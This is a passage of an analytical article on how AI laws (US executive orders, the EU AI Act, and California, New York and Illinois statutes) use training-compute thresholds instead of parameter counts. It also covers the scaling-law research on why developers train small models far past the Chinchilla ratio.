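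Heim and Koessler also argued that a separate limit on parameters would add little. They expected developers to aim for the best ratio of parameters to data, in which case training compute already implies the number of parameters. This reasoning applies the Chinchilla result, although they did not cite the Chinchilla paper at that point.

The argument works equally well in reverse. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to a model with 289 billion parameters and 10²⁶ FLOP to one with 913 billion. If every developer built dense models and trained them at exactly this ratio, a law could use either compute or parameter count and cover the same models. Compute has an advantage over parameter count only because developers use other ratios and designs.

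### Did Chinchilla cause the change?

The three main proposals all cite Hoffmann and colleagues, but mostly for other purposes than to justify measuring compute.

| Proposal | Support for linking compute to capability | What it cites the Chinchilla paper for |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Kaplan and colleagues; Sutton | The growth of training compute; the compute that larger models would need |
| Anderljung and colleagues | A graph from Kaplan and colleagues; a 2023 review of scaling laws | An update to the 2020 scaling laws; smooth gains from compute, parameters and data; faster progress than forecasters expected |
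| Heim and Koessler | Hoffmann and colleagues; Kaplan and colleagues; Sutton; two other works | The link between compute and loss |

OpenAI recommended compute as a measure of progress in 2018, four years before Chinchilla, so Chinchilla did not start the move to compute for that purpose. The governance proposals also drew on work that predated Chinchilla. Shavit wrote that training compute "has proven to be an indicator for ML models' capabilities" and cited only the 2020 scaling laws and Sutton's 2019 essay. Shavit also credited Tim Hwang with drawing attention, in 2018, to how computing power could shape the social effects of AI.

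None of the three proposals credits Chinchilla with turning training compute from a research statistic into a proposed legal threshold. They came after Chinchilla, so it may have prompted the change, but the timing also fits other explanations. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, which made computing hardware a matter of security policy. ChatGPT appeared the following month and brought far more political attention to AI.

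Brundage and Lennart Heim were both already working on AI measurement or verification before DeepMind published its result, which is further evidence of continuity. Brundage worked on the GPT-2 release, the 2020 report on verifiable claims and the 2023 proposal for regulating frontier AI. Heim co-wrote the survey of 123 systems, published a month before Chinchilla, and the 2024 defence of thresholds.

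Some direct evidence supports the more modest claim that Chinchilla strengthened the case for compute. Heim and Koessler cite it as evidence that compute tracks loss, but it is only one of five works they cite for this. Anderljung and colleagues note in a caption to the graph from Kaplan and colleagues that the Chinchilla paper has "updated" those scaling laws, treating it as a refinement of a relationship they already accepted.

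The result could also count against relying on compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* mentions the best ratio of data to parameters in its discussion of limits to scaling. If larger models need much more text, a shortage of text could stop developers from turning extra compute into better models. The article cites an estimate that language models will run out of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

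None of the three proposals rejects a parameter threshold on the grounds that Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat a 530-billion-parameter model on most shared tests. That comparison was a logical argument against parameter count, so its absence is evidence against the remaining possibility, that Chinchilla strengthened the case for compute mainly by discrediting parameter count. Heim and Koessler, the only ones to weigh parameter count as an alternative, object to it because of mixture-of-experts models and pruning. The problem with mixture-of-experts models was already visible in 2021 in Google's Switch Transformer, which had more than a trillion parameters.

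Researchers' silence about the weakness of parameter count is not conclusive. By 2023 they may have considered the weakness too obvious to mention, and they had little reason to argue against a threshold that nobody was proposing. The EU's AI Act still keeps parameter count as a secondary criterion.

The citations support only the claim that Chinchilla somewhat strengthened an existing case, though they cannot show everything that influenced these authors. Without Chinchilla, researchers would still have had the 2020 scaling laws, a visible supply of chips and a measure that follows cost, but they would have had less reason to think that a parameter threshold would work badly for dense models.

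## Which quantities the laws measure

*Frontier AI Regulation* offered 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a threshold. Less than four months later, the US government adopted the same number in Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order contained both a parameter count and an operation count. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that keep only the operation count, and the European Union has moved toward doing the same.

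### An order with both measures

*Executive Order 14110* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its parameter count. The model had to be trained on broad data, contain "at least tens of billions of parameters" and work across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or evading human control.

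Companies developing potential dual-use foundation models had to tell the government about their training runs, security measures and safety test results. The Secretary of Commerce was to set the technical conditions for reporting. Until then, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes.

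The parameter count made almost no difference alongside the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A dense model with 10 billion parameters would have to train on about 1,700 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, about 50 times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on. Any realistic language model over the threshold would therefore have had tens of billions of parameters anyway.

A biological model could meet the operation threshold but not the parameter threshold. A model with 5 billion parameters reaches 10²³ operations after training on 3.3 trillion tokens of sequence data, but it does not have "tens of billions" of parameters. The interim rule covered "any model" above the operation threshold, which suggests the operation count would have determined whether such a model was covered. However, the duty applied to companies working on potential dual-use foundation models, so the wording leaves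 some doubt.

The order measured computing clusters by speed. Companies had to report clusters with fast internal networks and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a cluster would complete 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days at full speed, or in 23 to 39 days at the 30% to 50% of peak speed typical of large training runs.

The order had no rule on whether fine-tuning counted towards the 10²⁶. President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. Its number lived on, though. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by a Washington think tank, describes the high thresholds in later American bills as inspired by the order. (CSIS expands FLOPs as operations "per second", which would turn 10²⁶ into a speed a million times that of the order's clusters.)

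### The EU's two levels

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose AI models. All developers must meet basic duties, such as having a copyright policy. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

Under the EU AI Act, a model belongs to the upper level if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when the model's total training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the legal test is capability, a developer above the threshold can try to show that its model is less capable than the Act presumes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the developer.

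The Commission can also place a model below 10²⁵ in the upper level, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The first criterion is the number of parameters, for which the Annex sets no threshold. The others include the size or quality of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users.

For the lower level, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of tasks, but sets no numerical threshold. The only figure is in recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the legal articles. It states that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general.

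### From a billion parameters to 10²³ operations

In July 2025 the Commission replaced this parameter count with an operation count. Under its guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

The European Commission said it uses compute because this measure reflects both model size and the amount of training data, so one threshold can cover both, and because developers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission also called compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and said it might change its approach.

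This is the clearest official case of operations replacing parameters. The reasoning resembles Chinchilla's lesson that a model's size means little without the amount of training text, but the Commission did not cite Hoffmann and colleagues for that reasoning. It cited the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues for the 6ND formula. It also presented the change as building on recital 98, which already paired the billion parameters with "a large amount of data".

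To find the number, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters. The ratios in the table are calculated from its figures. For models B and H, the Commission estimated compute from chip-hours and did not give token counts.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 870 | 7.5 × 10²² |
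| B (images) | 1 billion | – | – | 10²³ |
| C | 600 million | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| D | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 12,000 | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 21,000 | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 4,800 | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| G | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 3,800 | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| H | 1 billion | – | – | 6.5 × 10²³ |

All six models with known token counts were trained on far more tokens than the Chinchilla ratio of 20 per parameter. At that ratio, a model with a billion parameters takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, about 1/800 of the Commission's threshold of 10²³ FLOP, and a model would need 29 billion parameters to reach the threshold. The equivalence between a billion parameters and 10²³ FLOP reflects how companies trained small models in 2025, and it would have been badly wrong a few years earlier. OpenAI's 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3,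 for example, used about 4.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold.

Using training compute instead of parameter count also changes which models the rule covers. Model A has the most parameters of the eight but is the only one clearly below the threshold of 10²³ FLOP. Model C has the fewest parameters but is above the threshold. A cut-off at a billion parameters would have included A and left out C.

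The Commission's consultation paper had proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Its examples included several models below 10²³ FLOP that academic groups or non-profit organisations had trained for research. The Commission decided that these did not represent the models the Act was meant for, so it dropped them and raised the threshold to 10²³ FLOP.

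Neither threshold is absolute. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below 10²³ can still count as general-purpose. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, though they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with a longer deadline for older models, and the Commission's power to impose fines began a year later.

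### What the EU counts

Some governance proposals would have counted only pretraining. The AI Act counts more than that, because recital 111 includes activities that improve a model's capabilities before release, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The European Commission turned this into a list:

| Counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Evaluations and safety testing |
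| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including data the developer then discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges into the new one | Training a stronger model from which the new one learns by distillation |
| Any other compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters | Training separate reward models; failed experiments; repeating calculations to save memory |

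Generating synthetic data can add a lot to the compute that counts toward the threshold. Suppose a developer uses a model with 100 billion active parameters to write 10 trillion tokens of private training text. At two operations per active parameter per token, that takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, before the new model trains on any of the text. The compute used to train the model that wrote the text does not count.

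For the 10²³ threshold, the Commission uses a narrower total of only the compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters. The same model can therefore have two official totals, depending on which threshold a developer is checking.

Developers can count operations with the 6ND formula or estimate them from the chips used and their running time, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a model that took 1.1 × 10²⁵. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, so using the less precise arithmetic that chips perform faster does not lower the total.

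The guidelines recommend 6ND for some large dense models, but a footnote misstates the condition for using it. The footnote requires a model's parameter count to be well above one twelfth of the number of input tokens. For an input of 128,000 tokens, that is only about 11,000 parameters, so every language model would pass. Kaplan and colleagues had stated the condition in terms of a model's width. GPT-3 would barely meet their condition at 128,000 tokens, and 6ND seriously undercounts the total training compute at that length.

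Developers must estimate a model's training compute before the main pretraining run begins. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. If not, they must keep track of the total, because any later training they do on the same model adds to it.

A company that modifies another company's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If it cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ or 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

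The European Commission set the limit as a fraction of the original model's training compute because training on a given amount of text takes more compute for a larger model. An ordinary modification doesn't change the parameter count, N, so if compute is estimated as 6ND, N cancels out and the limit is a third of the original number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be 5.2 trillion tokens. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says it expects most fine-tuning to fall below the limit.

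### Operations and money in the American states

California's first attempt, SB 1047, set thresholds for both operations and cost. Its final text covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if the computing power cost over $100 million at market prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

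The cost condition might have been the harder of the two to meet, because $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations at the low rental prices behind the estimate of $7 million for 10²⁵. As computing gets cheaper, a model would need more operations to reach $100 million and be covered.

Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with no cost condition. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Developers with annual revenues above $500 million have additional duties.

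An earlier version of SB 53 also covered some models below the compute threshold. According to the analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lawmakers removed these models from the bill to meet objections. They also raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million. The final law includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may become dangerous and require further legislation.

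California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria resemble the practical reasons Heim and Koessler gave for measuring compute.

The original text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, set a broader test. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, and any model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million. At the same low rental prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, so the Act could have covered a distilled model trained with less than a tenth of the operations in the main threshold.

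Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops the cost condition and the distillation clause and uses California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue limit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

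Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Illinois was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require yearly independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same 10²⁶ threshold, rule on later training and revenue limit. Most of the act takes effect in January 2027, and the rules on safety frameworks and audits follow a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

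The three states count later training, but their definitions lack the EU's detail on synthetic data, merged models and margins of error. They also differ from the EU on modifications by other companies. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 6 × 10²⁴. The total exceeds 10²⁶, so the result would apparently be a frontier model in all three states. In the EU, the addition would be far below the one-third threshold, at about 6% of the original compute.

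It is less clear whether the second company would have any duties. California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and this company used only a small part of the total. The Illinois law omits those words and refers to anyone who trains a frontier model with enough computing power. The difference could affect companies that build on open models close to the threshold.

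### Federal bills and a threshold without a number

In June 2026 members of Congress circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, its definition of a frontier model largely follows the state laws, but the draft adds a revenue threshold for frontier developers as well as for large ones.

The FRONTIER Act followed in July. Its text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) uses the 10²⁶ threshold and counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and substantial modifications toward it. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the sponsors, also lists revenue and expenditure thresholds. A new Commerce Department official could raise all three. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested lowering the compute threshold over time, but raising it would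 keep the law focused on a few leading developers as their computing budgets grow.

Members introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees (LegiScan, 2026). Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, but it had not become law by the start of December 2026.

Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, classifies models by their cyber capabilities rather than by parameters or computing operations. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose whether to take part. Trump's order has no interim threshold like the count of computing operations that Biden's order used until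 the government settled on better conditions.

### What parameter counts still do

The EU is the only one of these jurisdictions where parameter count still has a legal role. The Commission can use it as one of the criteria for placing a model in the upper level. A developer who disputes that its model belongs there is also "strongly advised" to report the count, along with the model's architecture and training data. In both cases, parameter count is one piece of evidence among several and has no cut-off. Recital 98 of the Act still refers to a billion parameters, but the Commission now uses 10²³ FLOP.

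Elsewhere, the laws treat parameters as something to protect or publish. California, New York and Illinois define "model weights" as numerical parameters and require large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The EU exempts some open-source models from part of its paperwork, but only if the developer publishes their parameters. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines an AI model as a "set of parameter values or weights", regardless of how many there are.

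The table compares the tests as of early December 2026. "Revenue" means that some or all of the duties apply depending on a developer's annual revenue.

| Rule | Status | Parameter test | FLOP test | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Rescinded January 2025 | Tens of billions, in a definition | 10²⁶; 10²³ for biological sequence data | Dangerous capabilities; speed of clusters |
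| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | A billion, in recital 98 | 10²³, in the guidelines | Generality; type of output |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | In force | One criterion for designation, no number | 10²⁵ | Capabilities; number of users |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | None | 10²⁶; 3 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning | Compute cost |
| California SB 53 | In force | None | 10²⁶ | Revenue |
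| New York RAISE Act, original | Replaced March 2026 | None | 10²⁶ | Compute cost; distillation |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Takes effect January 2027 | None | 10²⁶ | Revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 and 2028 | None | 10²⁶ | Revenue |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | None | Largely as in the state laws | Revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Not passed, since revised | None | 10²⁶ | Revenue; expenditure |
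| Executive Order 14409 | Signed June 2026, voluntary | None | None | Classified tests of cyber capability |

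## Why developers train small models past the optimal point

Developers trained the small models on which the European Commission based its 10²³ threshold on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, 3,000 times the Chinchilla ratio. This wastes compute by the Chinchilla standard, which counts only training and leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards.

Running a model can easily cost more than training it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites a report that inference took 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021. Meta reported a share of 65% for a language model in 2022.

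### Adding inference to the cost

Meta made this argument when it introduced its first Llama models, less than a year after Chinchilla. *LLaMA* (2023) objects that the Chinchilla approach "disregards the inference budget". A large model may be the cheapest to train to a given level of performance, but a smaller one trained for longer will cost less overall if enough people use it.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the argument into a calculation. If S is the number of tokens a model processes for its users over its lifetime, including both their requests and its answers, then:

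lifetime compute ≈ 6ND + 2NS

Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the lowest loss at a fixed amount of compute, whereas Sardana and colleagues looked for the N and D that reach a fixed loss with the least lifetime compute. They had to solve for N and D numerically, because adding S leaves no simple formula for the answer.

With the refitted constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, Chinchilla's avoidable loss is 0.157. For a model with 30 billion parameters, limited size alone contributes 0.109. To match Chinchilla, the model can have only 0.047 of loss from limited text, which takes 5.0 trillion training tokens.

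Training this smaller model takes 9.0 × 10²³ FLOP, about 3.1 × 10²³ more than Chinchilla. It then uses 60 billion operations for each token it processes for users, compared with Chinchilla's 140 billion. This saves 80 billion operations per token, which offsets the extra training compute after 3.9 trillion tokens.

The table repeats the calculation for other sizes. All six models have the same predicted loss.

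| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Served tokens needed to break even with Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | – |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 42 | 6.2 × 10²³ | 0.9 trillion |
| 40 billion | 2.9 trillion | 72 | 6.9 × 10²³ | 1.8 trillion |
| 30 billion | 5.0 trillion | 166 | 9.0 × 10²³ | 3.9 trillion |
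| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 810 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 14 trillion |
| 15 billion | 76 trillion | 5,100 | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 57 trillion |

The first reductions in size require little extra training compute. Going from 70 billion to 50 billion parameters adds only 6%, but going from 20 billion to 15 billion more than triples the compute. Below about 10.7 billion parameters, the size term alone exceeds Chinchilla's avoidable loss, so by this formula no amount of training text would let the model match Chinchilla.

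The best size depends on how much people will use the model, which the developer has to guess before training. For a model that will serve 10 trillion tokens, the best size is about 35 billion parameters, trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. Its lifetime compute is 26% lower than Chinchilla's would be for the same use.

In Sardana and colleagues' own examples, the savings are similar. A developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters, and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens, can save 17% of lifetime compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text. A developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model, and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens, can save 28% by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text.

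These estimates are probably too favourable to small models. They use DeepMind's original constants, which came from a faulty fit and overstate how much extra text helps at this scale. With those constants, a 30-billion-parameter model would match Chinchilla after about 3 trillion tokens and take slightly less compute to train than Chinchilla did. With corrected constants, it would need about 5 trillion tokens.

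### Operations and dollars

Small models have another advantage that a count of operations leaves out. An operation usually costs more in inference than in training, because a model writes its answer one token at a time and the chip spends most of that time waiting for data from memory. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training and in reading requests, but only 1% in writing answers. They also allowed for cheaper chips and less precise arithmetic in inference, which partly offset the higher cost.

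A compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters that serves 2 trillion tokens uses only 1.3% more lifetime compute than the minimum for its quality, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest alternative. A developer who considered only compute would see almost no reason to choose a smaller model.

A phone's memory limits the size of the models it can run. By 2026, flagship phones could run models of up to about 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each, which take up 2 gigabytes, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Developers want such models because they answer quickly, work offline, and keep users' data on the device, as *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) explains for a 300-million-parameter model. Once a model is as large as the phone allows, developers can't switch to a larger one trained on less text, and training on more text is one of the few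 ways left to improve it.

### Can developers predict the result?

Most of DeepMind's experiments used fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter, so developers who went far beyond that could not be sure that the formula still held, or even that a small model would keep improving. To find out, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The smallest was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter. The larger ones were trained on up to 1,000 tokens per parameter, and none had levelled off by the end. Average scores on a collection of tests rose as the loss fell.

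However, when Sardana and colleagues fitted the loss formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated the benefit of training on more text. Adding the longer runs raised the estimate of the unavoidable loss, E, from 0.17 to 1.45. Even then, the formula did not fit the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model. The figure of 5 trillion tokens in the Chinchilla example is therefore more likely to be an underestimate than an overestimate.

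Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, had more success with prediction. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text, at 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They wrote the loss in terms of training compute C and the number of tokens per parameter, M:

L(C, M) = E + (aM^η + bM^−η) × C^−η

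A developer who keeps a fixed ratio of 320 tokens per parameter gets a higher loss for the same compute than one who keeps a ratio of 20. But because the exponent of C is the same for every M, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the avoidable loss by the same fraction for both.

Gadre and colleagues fitted this formula to five small models, one of them trained on 320 tokens per parameter. They used it to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, a run that took about 300 times as much compute as the five small ones together. The prediction was within 0.7% of the actual loss. That is accurate enough to plan a training run, but an error of that size could still hide real differences between models. At a loss of 2, it is 0.014, about half the predicted gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

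Gadre and colleagues' success is compatible with the overestimates that Sardana and colleagues found, because Gadre's fit included a heavily over-trained model. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, extended the evidence to 2,200 tokens per parameter. They also found a constant exponent for xLSTM, an alternative to the transformer that handles long texts with less compute.

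Test scores were harder to predict. Gadre and colleagues predicted the over-trained model's average error rate on 17 tasks to within 3.6%, but their method was unreliable for single tasks, even without over-training. On HellaSwag, its predictions for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained at 20 tokens per parameter were off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training text.

### From LLaMA to 80,000 tokens per parameter

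Meta moved further from the Chinchilla ratio with each generation of its models:

| Generation | Small model | Tokens per parameter | Larger model | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (February 2023) | 7 billion, 1 trillion tokens | 143 | 65 billion, 1.4 trillion tokens | 22 |
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | 7 billion, 2 trillion tokens | 286 | 70 billion, 2 trillion tokens | 29 |
| Llama 3 (April 2024) | 8 billion, 15 trillion tokens | 1,875 | 70 billion, 15 trillion tokens | 214 |

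In the first LLaMA generation, only the smaller models were far above the Chinchilla ratio of training text to parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-3 on most tests despite being more than ten times smaller. By Llama 3, even the 70-billion-parameter model was trained on ten times the recommended amount of text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes over-training its smaller models as using more compute in training to make inference more efficient.

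Llama 3 8B shows how large that trade can be. Its training took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than Chinchilla's. According to the refitted formula, a model with 34 billion parameters and 640 billion training tokens would have reached the same loss with 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth as much. The 8-billion-parameter model saves enough compute in inference to make up for the extra training after serving about 11 trillion tokens, which would take three years at 10 billion tokens a day. These figures assume DeepMind's training text and methods, so they are only a rough guide to a model from 2024. Because Meta publishes the parameters, the tokens processed by everyone who runs the model count toward that total, and much of the saving goes to them rather than to Meta.

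Other developers have gone much further with smaller models. The Chinese company Bilibili trained its Index-1.9B on 2.8 trillion tokens, or about 1,500 per parameter. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) credits recent gains in small models to both better data and training far past the compute-optimal point. The American company Liquid AI raised the training text for its 350-million-parameter model from 10 trillion to 28 trillion tokens, according to *LFM2.5-350M* (2026). That is 80,000 tokens per parameter, 4,000 times the Chinchilla ratio. Liquid AI also trained a 230-million-parameter model on 19 trillion tokens, a slightly higher ratio.

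Such models are extremely cheap to run. In Liquid AI's test, the 350-million-parameter model generated up to 40,400 tokens per second on a single H100 chip, or about 3.5 billion a day. Training it took about 5.9 × 10²² FLOP, a tenth of Chinchilla's total, even though the model is 200 times smaller.

The trend extends to larger models. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the number of training tokens per active parameter in openly available models had grown 3.1-fold per year since 2022. Recent models had around 400 tokens per parameter, about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

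Mixture-of-experts models complicate that comparison. In Epoch AI's table of models, DeepSeek-V3 has 400 training tokens per active parameter but only 22 when all its parameters are counted. For Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter Chinese model from July 2025, the figures are 484 and 16. It is unclear how over-trained these models are, since the ratio of 20 comes from dense models. But the number of tokens per parameter has also risen among dense models, from 2 for BLOOM in July 2022 to 438 for EXAONE 4.0 32B in July 2025.

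The largest dense models in the table are much closer to the Chinchilla ratio. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 39 tokens per parameter, and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B on 26.

### Asking the same question many times

The lifetime calculation treats the quality of an answer as fixed once training ends. But developers can also improve answers by using more inference compute, for example by having the model try a problem many times. With a fixed amount of compute for each question, a small model can make more attempts than a large one.

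Suppose a large model solves a problem 30% of the time and a small one 10% of the time, but the small one can make 27 attempts with the compute the large one uses for one. If the attempts are independent, the small model has a 94% chance (1 − 0.9²⁷) of solving the problem at least once. Researchers call this probability pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, included these attempts in the choice of model size. They gave each model a budget of 6ND for training and 2Nk for inference (counted per token of output), and added a term for k to the loss formula:

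L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Halving the parameter count N doubles the number of attempts that the inference budget allows. This benefits smaller models through the last term and raises the best ratio of tokens to parameters. A second version of the method, which predicted pass@k directly and accounted for differences in question difficulty, favored even more over-training.

To test this, the team took 85 models from Porian and colleagues' experiments and trained 21 more on much more text per parameter. The 106 models ranged from 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table compares the best over-trained model with the best compute-optimal one on four of the eight tasks. The models in the table all used 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in training and had the same inference budget.

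| Task | Over-trained model, pass@k | Compute-optimal model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (final word of a passage) | 49.9% (37 million parameters) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple reasoning (synthetic) | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| SciQ (science questions) | 1.20% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

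The over-trained model performed better on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, the 37-million-parameter model had about 115 billion training tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, and could make 27 attempts, compared with two for the 455-million-parameter model.

This is good evidence that the best training ratio depends on how people will use a model, but weaker evidence about how far large developers should over-train. Some of the scores are close to zero, and the largest training budget was about 23,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's. Roberts and colleagues nevertheless extended their curves to 10²⁵ FLOP. On the over-trained models they tested, both versions somewhat overestimated performance, with errors of 2.8% and 8.4%.

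Pass@k also counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, even if nobody could tell which one. This scoring is reasonable for code with automatic tests or for proofs that a program can check. For an essay or medical advice, a user would still have to find the good answer among the bad ones.

The paper's appendix exaggerates how far existing models depart from the Chinchilla ratio because it reports tokens per parameter as multiples of that ratio. It states that Meta trained Llama 2 7B at about 290 times the recommended ratio, but the correct multiple is about 14. For two of Google's Gemma models, it gives 857 and 889 instead of about 43 and 44.

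### Diminishing returns and scarce text

Very small models eventually gain little from more text. In the refitted formula, a model with 350 million parameters has a loss of 0.515 due to its limited size. Increasing the text from 10 trillion to 28 trillion tokens, as Liquid AI did, would reduce the loss due to limited text from 0.037 to 0.025, a small gain for almost three times the compute. This ratio of tokens to parameters is also far outside the range of DeepMind's experiments. The extra training may still be worthwhile because training a model this small takes little compute.

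The supply of text is a more serious limit for large models. Sardana and colleagues assumed that developers would always have enough. At Llama 3 8B's ratio of tokens to parameters, a model with 405 billion parameters would need about 760 trillion tokens, 17 times as many as DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash. Developers can repeat text, but Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that this helps only up to a point. A developer with a fixed collection of text therefore tends to over-train its small models much more than its large ones, as Meta did when it trained all its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens.

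### Harder to fine-tune

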